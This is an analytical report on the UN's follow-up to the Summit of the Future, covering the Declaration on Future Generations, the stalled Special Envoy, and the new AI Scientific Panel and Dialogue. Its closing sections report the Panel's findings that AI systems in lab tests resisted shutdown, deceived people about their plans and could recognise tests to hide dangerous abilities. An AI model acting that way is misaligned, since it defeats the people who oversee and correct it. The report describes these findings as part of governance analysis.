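Javier Surasky, an analyst who follows UN negotiations, criticized the declaration's lack of substance while it could still be changed. His *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1* (2024) sorted the clauses of the first revision into old and new. He found only one new commitment focused on future generations, to promote solidarity and dialogue between generations, and no new principles apart from a reference to digital change. He also objected that the draft had no mention of intergenerational justice, no real representation for future people, and no method for sharing costs and benefits between them and people alive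 today. He welcomed its definition of future generations, which he called the first in an international text, and two actions meant to build long-term thinking into the UN.

Later drafts met very little of this criticism. The second revision used the word "justice" in connection with generations only to observe that many national legal systems, cultures and religions promote it. The one new commitment Surasky had found became a guiding principle, so it was no longer among the governments' pledges. Governments promised to protect the poorest from bearing an unfair share of the costs, but this concerns fairness between rich and poor people more than between present and future ones. The draft Surasky saw had only listed options for follow-up. Governments later made a firmer commitment, but chose the least demanding option.

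He also wanted a strategy for dealing with uncertainty about what future people will need. Hale and colleagues' answer was that governments don't have to predict what people in 2200 will want if they concentrate on keeping those people alive and free to choose for themselves. This is sensible, but it depends on a commitment to reduce existential risk, which the Declaration lacks.

### The needs of people alive now

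The most serious objection is that concern for future people could displace the rights and development of poor people alive today. Hale and colleagues raised it themselves, asking why anyone should spend scarce time and effort on the future "when we in the present are so in need". Some low- and middle-income countries had already made a similar complaint about *Our Common Agenda*.

The published revisions do not attribute changes to particular delegations, so it is harder to establish who pressed the point during the drafting. The changes suggest that developing countries did. In the third revision, the co-facilitators added references to the right to development and to the special difficulties of African, least developed, landlocked and small island countries. They also added the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more about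 climate change. Developing countries have defended these ideas at the UN for decades.

Governments answer the objection mainly by denying that there is a conflict. In the preamble, they describe investment in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law as "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations. They also promise to meet present needs in a way that protects future ones, "while leaving no one behind". The advocates had made a similar argument in the September memo, describing spending on today's mothers and grandmothers as a down payment on their descendants' well-being.

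This is right for some policies, such as pandemic prevention. Going by Hale and colleagues' figures, the world was probably spending about $20 billion a year on it before COVID-19, and the pandemic's lasting economic cost may exceed $50 trillion. Doubling that spending for ten years would cost another $200 billion, and would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such pandemic in that decade by 0.4 percentage points. People could support this without caring about the distant future, because most of those who benefited would already be alive.

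Other policies do involve a conflict. A poor country that leaves its coal in the ground gives up income now, and much of the benefit goes to people born later, mostly in other countries. A health ministry can't spend the same money on both malaria nets and preparing for a pathogen that may never exist. Governments partly address this when they promise that "the poorest and most vulnerable" will not bear disproportionate costs. That is a fair rule about who should pay, but it came with no funding and doesn't help a government decide how much to give up.

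The preamble's claim also weakens the case for the declaration itself. If ordinary development were always the most effective way to help future generations, there would be little need for a separate declaration, let alone an envoy. The case for special institutions depends on some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, not being reduced by development alone, and governments left those dangers out.

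The objection is stronger against longtermism than against the Declaration. Someone who gives equal weight to every future person, and expects there to be quadrillions of them, may conclude that a tiny reduction in extinction risk matters more than ending poverty. The Declaration makes no such comparison and does not mention how many people may live in the future. A finance minister could comply with it fully without diverting any money from people alive today.

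In FARSIGHT's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come*, Daniella Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, feared that the idea would be "watered down by tying the notion to a lot of existing issues". Its advocates had themselves tied it to the development goals, probably because they doubted that a majority of governments would accept it otherwise. They were likely right about the votes, but the link did water down the idea, as Tilbury had feared.

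### The Envoy who never arrived

For a few weeks after the Summit, the Envoy's appointment looked certain. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the Envoy "in the coming weeks", according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026). By early November, PassBlue had published an article on possible candidates, *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). The United Nations University's *Coming Soon* suggested judging the Envoy by how many governments had set up foresight teams by the following June.

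Many groups outside effective altruism had campaigned for the post. The World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy reports in *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations* that in March 2024 it and 29 other organisations launched an alliance whose demands included an Envoy.

By the next June there was still no Envoy. Adam Day of the UN University reports in the IPI Global Observatory's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* that a budget committee of member states rejected Guterres's request for a new post that month, and that his proposed budget for 2026 did not include one. *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page on the UN's public tracker, nevertheless lists a completed milestone, because officials had prepared a job description and a budget proposal "ready for consideration when relevant". It also lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold"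 because of the UN's finances and the UN80 reforms. Tilbury found it still on hold in August 2026, and there is no sign that Guterres has appointed anyone since.

Lack of money is one reason, but probably not the only one. The UN's Envoy on Technology, a post Guterres first filled in 2021, is a close precedent, and its office ran on voluntary contributions. The office received about $5.3 million between January 2021 and November 2024, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). That is roughly $1.4 million a year, or 0.04 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026. The largest donors were the European Union and a private foundation.

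An Envoy for Future Generations could have started in the same way if donors had been willing. But hiring a senior official to represent future people would have been awkward while the UN was dismissing thousands of staff. Governments had also avoided asking for the post in the Declaration, so they could refuse to fund it without breaking a promise.

Day thought the refusal was a mistake and that UN80 made the Envoy more useful. Governments were looking for cuts of about 20 per cent with no agreed way to decide which of the UN's tasks mattered most. An Envoy could have pressed them to consider the long-term effects of each cut, for example to disaster response, and could have spoken for small countries and young people who felt shut out of the process. Day conceded that an Envoy could not compel governments or directly influence the budget. This makes the proposal look fairly modest, since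 the UN already has principles for considering future generations and Guterres's own staff could apply them.

The coming change of Secretary-General has had no visible effect on the Envoy so far, but it could. Guterres proposed the role himself and governments took note of the proposal, so his successor may drop it, revive it or give the role to an existing official. The successor must still deliver the report for 2028, because governments requested it from whoever holds the office.

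### Getting ready for 2028

In December 2024 the Secretariat requested $8.5 million for the first year of work on the three Summit texts, but none of it was for the Declaration. The Pact was to receive $5.2 million and the Global Digital Compact $3.3 million. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* (2024) reports that Britain and the United States both supported the Pact, and that Britain regretted the large cuts that the advisory committee had recommended. Governments then approved only $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD.

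A separate project in Guterres's office, *Advancing Our Common Agenda*, had $940,227 from February 2025 to July 2026 to coordinate work on the Pact and build a tracking tool. Some of this money must have helped with the Declaration, but it covered the whole follow-up to the Summit.

Within the UN, the work depends mostly on people with other jobs. Guterres's office leads a task team on future generations, listed in the Stimson Center's *Flagship Initiative #2*, and is also responsible for setting up a network of focal points (contact people) across UN agencies. The network was due to meet for the first time in early 2026. Tilbury still called it "incoming" in August, which suggests it had not done much by then. She argues that institutions change through this kind of unglamorous work. She may be right, but focal points with no budget or time set aside can easily end up holding the role in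 name only.

Governments did not create the permanent forum that the advocates wanted. Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal group of countries that support the Declaration. For now, countries that dislike the subject can ignore the group. Hale and colleagues had listed an "informal grouping of interested member states" as one possible form for a forum, and thought it might grow into something more formal.

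The progress report is at an early stage too. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)* gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for starting to collect material from UN agencies. Early that year officials still listed the step as not started, which is not alarming because the report isn't due for at least two years. The planned sources are more of a concern, because Guterres's office leads the UN's work on the Declaration and will also write the report, with material from other parts of the UN. The joint submission had asked for reviews of whether each government was keeping its promises, but governments have not agreed to supply national reports.

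The review meeting is scheduled. Philemon Yang, a former President of the General Assembly, wanted to link it with the review of the whole Pact and the 2027 review of the Compact, according to IISD. Linking them could bring in more heads of government, but it could also leave little time to discuss future generations.

| Instrument | Mandate | Money and staff | Independent information | Authority to act | Evidence of use |
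|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy | None: governments took note of a proposal | None: governments rejected the post | None | None | None |
| Review meeting and report | Clear: a decision and a request, for the session starting in 2028 | No separate funding in the 2025 request | Weak: Guterres's office collects material from UN agencies | Governments can discuss and recommend | Too early to tell |
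| Task team and focal points | Indirect: the Declaration calls for long-term thinking across the UN | Staff with other duties | Possible, but none published so far | None | No known decision based on their work |

The mandate for the meeting and report is the one clear gain, because it guarantees that the subject will come up again. UNESCO's 1997 declaration gave advocates no such guarantee. None of these instruments gives the UN a new way to detect or respond to catastrophic risks.

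### The European Union and individual countries

The most substantial response has come from the European Commission, which adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact. Tilbury, who advises the Commission on related subjects, says the strategy has three parts. Under the first, the Commission will use foresight and impact assessments more systematically and add its "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals affect young people, to its formal policymaking rules. The second deals with education, jobs, housing, health and inherited wealth, and the third with differences between thriving and declining regions. The Commission will also develop an index of fairness between generations and report on its progress in early 2028, in time for the UN's review.

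Tilbury contrasts this with the UN's failure to appoint an Envoy, and credits the EU with turning a declaration into a strategy and a named commissioner within eighteen months. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's President, announced in July 2024 that she would have a commissioner responsible for fairness between generations, two months before governments adopted the Declaration. The EU would therefore probably have produced some kind of strategy without the Declaration. The UN process may have affected how the Commission presented the strategy and the date of the progress report.

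Most of what Tilbury describes is for people who are already alive. Young Europeans who can't afford a home have a strong claim on their governments, but they are not "generations that do not yet exist". The advocates had fought for and won that distinction at the UN, and the Commission's approach largely blurs it again. Better foresight and impact assessments could help future people, depending on how far ahead officials look. Nothing in Tilbury's account suggests that the strategy deals with engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

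The evidence from individual countries is weaker. *One Year in Practice*, by the School of International Futures, a British non-profit that promotes foresight, includes the "Generation Test", which the Dutch government uses to consider fairness between generations when it makes policy. The group's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* lists innovations elsewhere, including a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate, citizen-led debates on national wealth in Norway and a movement for a "wellbeing economy" in Portugal. The group presents these as the Declaration's principles in practice, which falls short of claiming that the Declaration caused them. The Netherlands helped to lead the drafting, so its interest in the subject clearly predates the Declaration.

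The Welsh, Finnish and Singaporean bodies are older still. Hale told FARSIGHT that about 40 countries had parliamentary groups or communities concerned with the future, and that he saw no reason there could not be 190 in ten years. He compared the Declaration with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which helped to inspire treaties, courts and national laws over several decades. The comparison is encouraging because it shows that such texts can matter even if their effects take decades. But the Universal Declaration consists largely of specific rights, which lawyers could turn into treaty articles, while drafters removed the rights of future generations from the newer text.

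A national law or court ruling that cited the Declaration as part of its justification would be good evidence of influence. So far, the clearest examples of people using the text come from campaigners. On the Declaration's first anniversary, the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* cited the clause on the Envoy and urged governments to support an appointment that year. Generation Squeeze, a Canadian organisation, wrote to Canada's UN mission with the same request.

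## How did the Summit lead to two United Nations bodies on AI?

Like the Declaration on Future Generations, the Global Digital Compact is not binding, but in it governments decided to create two bodies: a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They agreed on the details eleven months after the Summit, on 26 August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325.

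The process that led to the two bodies began with one line on regulating AI in Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* says he had already proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, although the body did not start work until October 2023. The UN would therefore probably have produced some advice on AI without the Summit. The Summit added a deadline and a text in which governments could promise to act on the advice.

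### What the advocates asked for in 2023

Guterres's technology envoy collected ideas for the Compact in early 2023. The Simon Institute wrote its submission to be "maximally complementary" to those other organisations had already sent. Because it tried not to repeat common requests, any of its requests that governments later met would be fairly good evidence of its influence.

It made four main requests, all prompted by the worry that nobody could reliably align foundation models with human values:

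- The UN should build up AI expertise, with scholarships for people from poorer countries and AI forecasters in the planned Futures Lab.
- Organisations that audit AI systems should have an international forum, modelled on one that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear regulators.
- Governments and companies should report AI incidents publicly in compatible formats, and whistleblowers should have legal protection.
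- Standards bodies should develop safety standards that countries with different values could all use.

The Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) includes a request for the UN to create a scientific panel on AI "similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". It reports the results of a March 2023 exercise with 41 people from 25 organisations, including the AI company DeepMind, the OECD, several think tanks and the Simon Institute, which did not ask for a panel itself. The participants put forward 224 ideas and cast 458 votes on the main ones. They also wanted the UN to bring all countries together to discuss AI, since existing forums covered only some countries or some issues. Their other proposals included a database of AI accidents and an agreement on procedures for autonomous weapons, including consideration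 of a ban on letting machines control nuclear launches.

Six months before the advisory body existed, the Future of Life Institute had given the UN rough versions of both the Panel and the Dialogue. It is hard to give the institute much credit for either, because it had gathered the ideas from other people. Comparisons with the climate panel were common, and Hale, Ord and their co-authors had made one that January. Most diplomats would also think first of a UN meeting to discuss AI, which is what the Dialogue is.

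### The advisory body and the Compact

The UN AI Advisory Body argued that existing efforts left out most of the world. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. It was also concerned that companies with expensive AI laboratories knew far more than anyone else.

It recommended a panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI and the development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments would meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks, and could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The body also proposed an exchange for AI standards and a small AI office close to the Secretary-General, but Resolution 79/325 provides for neither.

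The final report came out in September 2024, the month of the Summit, too late to give the negotiators the idea of a panel. But the interim report had already included something similar, and the panel was in drafts of the Compact by August, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024).

That paper came out of a workshop held by an Oxford research group and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its 24 authors included both founders of the Simon Institute and the Future of Life Institute's UN representative. They did not necessarily agree with every point, but the paper is good evidence of what people close to effective altruism were considering just before governments promised a panel.

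Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write the other every year, for a different host, and cover only the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely technical process led by scientists under the UN might dilute the material on risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Panel that governments created a year later is quite close to the model they warned against, since scientists write its annual report, which covers opportunities as well as risks.

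### Seven months of drafting

Negotiations on the two bodies began in January 2025, led by Spain and Costa Rica. Outside organisations had three weeks in February to send in ideas, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

The first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed that the Panel look ahead, give early warnings and start new research on what countries lacked. In the resolution, governments confined it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel still describes it as an early-warning system, although the resolution gave it a narrower role.

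The drafts differed most on who would control the Panel. In March the co-facilitators proposed a Panel of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, plus an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarizes the proposal in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

In late April, three Oxford-affiliated researchers responded with a detailed alternative, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). One of them, Robert Trager, also works with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism. They wanted to replace the advisory committee with a council of 40 governments, which would approve the experts and the annual report. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority,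 so no single government could block a finding, though any could add a footnote of dissent. The 15 to 20 experts could not be current employees of a government or an AI company, or earn significant consulting fees from either.

Morse and colleagues wanted four working groups under the experts, each with 15 to 20 people, bringing the total to between 75 and 100. One group would cover the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, including deliberate misuse and loss of control, and suggest thresholds for judging how dangerous a system was. Governments did not adopt this part of the plan, which was the most relevant to catastrophic risk. They refer to "risks" in the resolution without naming catastrophic ones.

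The next draft, in mid-May, proposed a single panel of 40. A committee of 20 would choose the panel's members, and a new "Plenary on AI" within the General Assembly would elect half of that committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Three weeks later, the co-facilitators dropped both the committee and the plenary. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had the Secretary-General recommend 40 people and the Assembly appoint them. This was simpler and cheaper, but it gave the Secretary-General's staff most of the influence over who served.

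Civil-society groups had more success on conflicts of interest. In April, they asked in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that panel members keep disclosing their interests after appointment. The resolution's second revision only "encourages" disclosure, but the third requires it, and the requirement remained. The resolution does not include Oxford's stricter rule, which would have excluded people with current ties to industry.

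The plans for the Dialogue's outcome changed with almost every draft. In May, its co-chairs were to prepare a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. In June, this became a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact, and then a separate resolution. By July, the fourth revision had restored a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review. The published drafts don't show which governments resisted the stronger versions.

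The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had kept its priorities, especially help with AI skills and infrastructure, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

| Request | Made by | Result in resolution 79/325 | Who else wanted it |
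|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific body like the climate panel | Future of Life Institute consultation | Mostly met, without the climate panel's government approval | UN AI Advisory Body and many others |
| A UN forum open to all countries | Future of Life Institute consultation | Met | UN AI Advisory Body |
| Scholarships and AI expertise | Simon Institute | Partly met: a topic for the Dialogue, with no scholarships | Developing countries in general |
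| An international forum on auditing | Simon Institute | Not met | Not in the UN's main proposals |
| Shared reports of AI incidents | Simon Institute; Future of Life Institute consultation | Not met | UN AI Advisory Body |
| Compatible safety standards | Simon Institute | Partly met: compatible approaches to governance are a topic for the Dialogue | UN AI Advisory Body |
| An agreement on autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute consultation | Ruled out, since both bodies cover only non-military AI | Long-running campaigns against such weapons |
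| A council of governments to approve reports | Morse and colleagues | Not met | Pouget and colleagues also wanted governments closely involved |
| Experts without current ties to industry or government | Morse and colleagues | Not met: members must disclose conflicts | Civil-society groups wanted safeguards against corporate influence |
| Four fixed working groups | Morse and colleagues | Not met: the Panel may set up its own | The co-facilitators also wanted working groups, but did not fix their subjects |
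| An annual report in time for the Dialogue | Morse and colleagues | Met | Already in the co-facilitators' February outline |
| Extra reports on urgent topics | Morse and colleagues | Met, as thematic briefs | UN AI Advisory Body and the February outline |

Governments fully or mostly met four of the twelve requests, and each of those four also had official support within the UN. They met no part of the most distinctive request, the Simon Institute's call for a forum on auditing. The early submissions alone provide little evidence of influence, though it could have come through conversations or the institute's later work on the Panel's design.

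### An IPCC for AI?

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people have often compared the Panel with the climate panel. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how differently the two work.

At the climate panel, scientists review the published research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. The process takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dismiss later, but critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of agreement.

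The AI Panel does not need governments to approve its reports, and the UN cannot review its findings, which makes an annual report possible. On the climate panel's schedule, a report begun when ChatGPT came out would appear between late 2027 and late 2029, when few people would still use the systems it described. But governments can ignore the AI Panel's report more easily than the climate panel's, because they never agreed to any of it.

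The 40 members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They are also unpaid, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The article warns that experts in poorer countries may find it hardest to spare the time. The institute also argues that international bodies that work by consensus are too slow for AI. This criticism is fair for the Dialogue but less so for the Panel, which needs agreement only among its own members.

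The Panel's members serve for three years, and all the first terms end on the same day in February 2029. Governments may decide before then whether to continue both bodies, and on what terms, when they review the Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. A trial period probably made the resolution easier to accept, and it gives governments a chance to correct mistakes. But the Panel will have little time to show that it is useful, and its members may hesitate to annoy governments that may soon decide its future.

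The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a principle that the climate panel also follows. The Panel can report that safeguards on a type of AI system often fail, but it cannot tell governments to license that system. This helps to keep countries with very different policies involved, and leaves the most difficult step, deciding what to do, to politicians. The thematic briefs follow the same principle, but the Panel can issue them at any time. They are its best way to respond to a sudden development, though the same 40 people who produce the annual report must find time to write them.

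Relying on existing research is a more serious limitation for AI than for climate, because climate scientists publish most of their data, while AI companies keep much of the most important information about their systems private. The Panel can consult outside experts informally, but it has no right to test a model or demand a company's records. On the five-part test, it therefore provides independent judgement more than independent information.

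Governments also excluded military AI, and they tightened the wording during the talks. By July the exclusion applied to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, as well as to the resolution itself. Military powers might not have accepted the Panel without it. But it leaves out autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command, which are among the more plausible ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. Military and civilian AI will also be hard to separate, because a model that finds security flaws for a software company can find them for an army.

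### Two days a year

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside other UN events. Meeting alongside other events saves money and travel, which matters to small delegations, but two days is very little time. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for four minutes, the speeches would take almost 13 hours, longer than two ordinary days of UN meetings. Companies, researchers and campaigners also take part.

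The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Governments use it to compare policies and discuss the Panel's report, and two co-chairs write a summary. The advisory body had compared the relationship between the Panel and the Dialogue to that between the climate panel and the annual UN climate conference, but governments at climate conferences negotiate under a treaty. The Dialogue's closest equivalent to a negotiated agreement is the set of "common understandings" due from its second meeting, in 2027, which need not include any commitments.

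Rival governments can more easily join a forum that has no power to make decisions, and many countries had no other forum in which to discuss AI with the United States and China. On the five-part test, though, neither body has authority to do more than publish and hold discussions.

### Staff and donors

In the resolution, governments asked Guterres to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged donations from governments, companies and foundations. The Panel therefore has no guaranteed budget, though its mandate is clear. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies oversee its Secretariat.

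The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 people in the Secretariat, including Gill. Nine are rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as its human rights office and its telecommunications agency. Two work on fundraising and logistics. Only three, from the United Nations University, help with drafting, and they answer to the Panel on content. Borrowing staff is cheap and brings in expertise from across the UN, but most of these people presumably have other work to do.

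The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel's report gives no amounts or conditions for these contributions and no declarations of members' interests. They don't allege that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

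Tucker and colleagues also want a firm separation between the Panel and Gill's office, which has its own policy goals. The UN replies that the Secretariat does not direct the scientific work. That may well be true, but the office provides the staff and raises the money, so it can still influence what the Panel has time to do. The climate panel also depends on voluntary contributions, but it has a standing committee that reviews its authors' confidential declarations of interest. The AI Panel could copy this at little cost.

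### Choosing the forty

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. About one applicant in 65 got a place. Gill's office, UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency reviewed the candidates, and Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. Under the resolution, he had to balance expertise with region and gender, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' own nominees, a phrase that was missing from the July draft but returned in the final text. The list had 19 women and 21 men, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Some members came from the private sector.

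The Assembly often approves appointments like these without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February the Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote.

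Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, citing links to Russian state institutions that it thought might create a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on a single list, Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other 39.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), she added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

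The United States had not forced a vote on the resolution itself six months earlier, but its opposition was public by September 2025. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, attacked the idea of global AI governance at the UN, according to *The ascent of AI diplomacy* (2025), a Washington Examiner opinion article that approved of the speech.

The charge of overreach poorly describes what governments had agreed, since neither body can regulate anything and the Panel cannot even recommend policy. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because the 2027 review could give both bodies more to do. Authoritarian influence is a worry at almost any UN body, and governments had tried to limit it by having members serve as individuals.

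Her complaint about the selection was stronger. The co-facilitators had proposed a selection committee in February 2025 and an independent appointment committee in May, and either would have made the choice more independent of Guterres's staff. Instead, three UN bodies reduced 2,600 applicants to 40, and governments could only accept or reject the result. Even so, the criteria were public, and a better procedure probably would not have changed the American vote.

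American opposition matters more than the vote of 117 to 2 suggests. According to the Panel's later figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American companies hold much of the information the Panel would need to assess the most advanced systems, and they have less reason to share it if their government rejects the Panel.

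Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Bengio had already led the British-backed scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues had wanted to keep that kind of report separate from the UN's.

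## What have the AI panel and the AI dialogue achieved so far?

By December 2026 the AI Panel had published one general report and one shorter brief, and the AI Dialogue had met once. The Panel has done more than the Dialogue about catastrophic risk. Its members warned in July that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and in September they discussed human extinction, which governments had left out of the Declaration on Future Generations. The Dialogue gave most of the world's governments a place to discuss AI, but its programme was mainly about sharing AI's benefits. Neither body can make a company withdraw a model, as the US government did by order in June 2026.

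### A report in three months

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. In between, its 40 members met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online, according to the United Nations edition of the report. That was a lot to ask of unpaid people with other jobs, and parts of the report were visibly rushed. For example, the disclaimer describes members' agreement with the findings as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

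The report covers seven domains, which the UN lists on its web page for the document, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

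Most of this has little to do with catastrophe. The Panel describes an AI programme in India that has screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. It also warns that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Examples like these give a health minister from a small country a reason to read the report.

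The co-chairs also have different priorities. In a joint interview with UN News, Ressa warned of an "information Armageddon" in which people cannot tell fact from fiction, while Bengio stressed deceptive behaviour by AI systems and the limits of what science can guarantee.

### Catastrophic harm and deception

The Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People might misuse powerful systems or lose control of them.

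The best evidence on misuse concerns computer security. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced AI models to look for flaws. These fixes protect Firefox users, but an attacker could use a similar model to find flaws that nobody has patched. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered pathogens, but the Panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

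The worry about control is mostly about AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel reports that researchers increasingly observe "deception" in practice, meaning that a system systematically misleads people about its knowledge, plans or capabilities.

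Companies and governments judge a model's safety largely by testing it before release, but some models can now recognise a test. A model that can also deceive might hide a dangerous ability until after release, so a good test result would be weak evidence of safety. The Panel concludes that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents. It sees some promise in methods for examining a model's internal workings, but outsiders can use some of these methods on a private model only if the company gives them deeper access.

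AI developers also reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to solve the control problem. In one set of tests, agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks that took up to two hours, though their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel notes that capabilities have improved since then, so these results understate what agents can now do.

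Governments could have read much of this five months earlier. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. Bengio, who chaired the work, is a member of the UN Panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, one of the 92 listed authors. The UN Panel cites the report for several important claims, including that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems.

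The July report added little new science on catastrophic risk, but it added political weight. The General Assembly had appointed the Panel members who wrote it, China and Russia had voted for them, and both countries have nationals on the Panel. Diplomats will now find it harder to dismiss loss of control as a worry of Western academics or effective altruists.

### Thin evidence and hidden disagreement

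The Panel gives seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies
- what it will do to jobs
- how far it helps people outside governments to make chemical and biological weapons
- its use of energy and other resources
- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether existing rules and codes work
- its long-run effects on individuals and societies

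Loss of control is not on the list, although members elsewhere say keeping agents controllable is an unsolved problem. The list is not meant to be complete, so the omission may not mean much. But the July report's evidence on AI systems resisting control comes largely from laboratories, and a model misbehaving in a test falls far short of a global catastrophe.

The Panel's job is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it does this well on economics. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while others project that GDP will be 5 to 7 per cent higher. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, whereas Danish data show almost no effect.

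The report gives no comparable range of views on loss of control. Members state only that none of them has to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether one member or fifteen objected to a finding. Britain had asked in February for published rules on how the Panel would handle disagreements.

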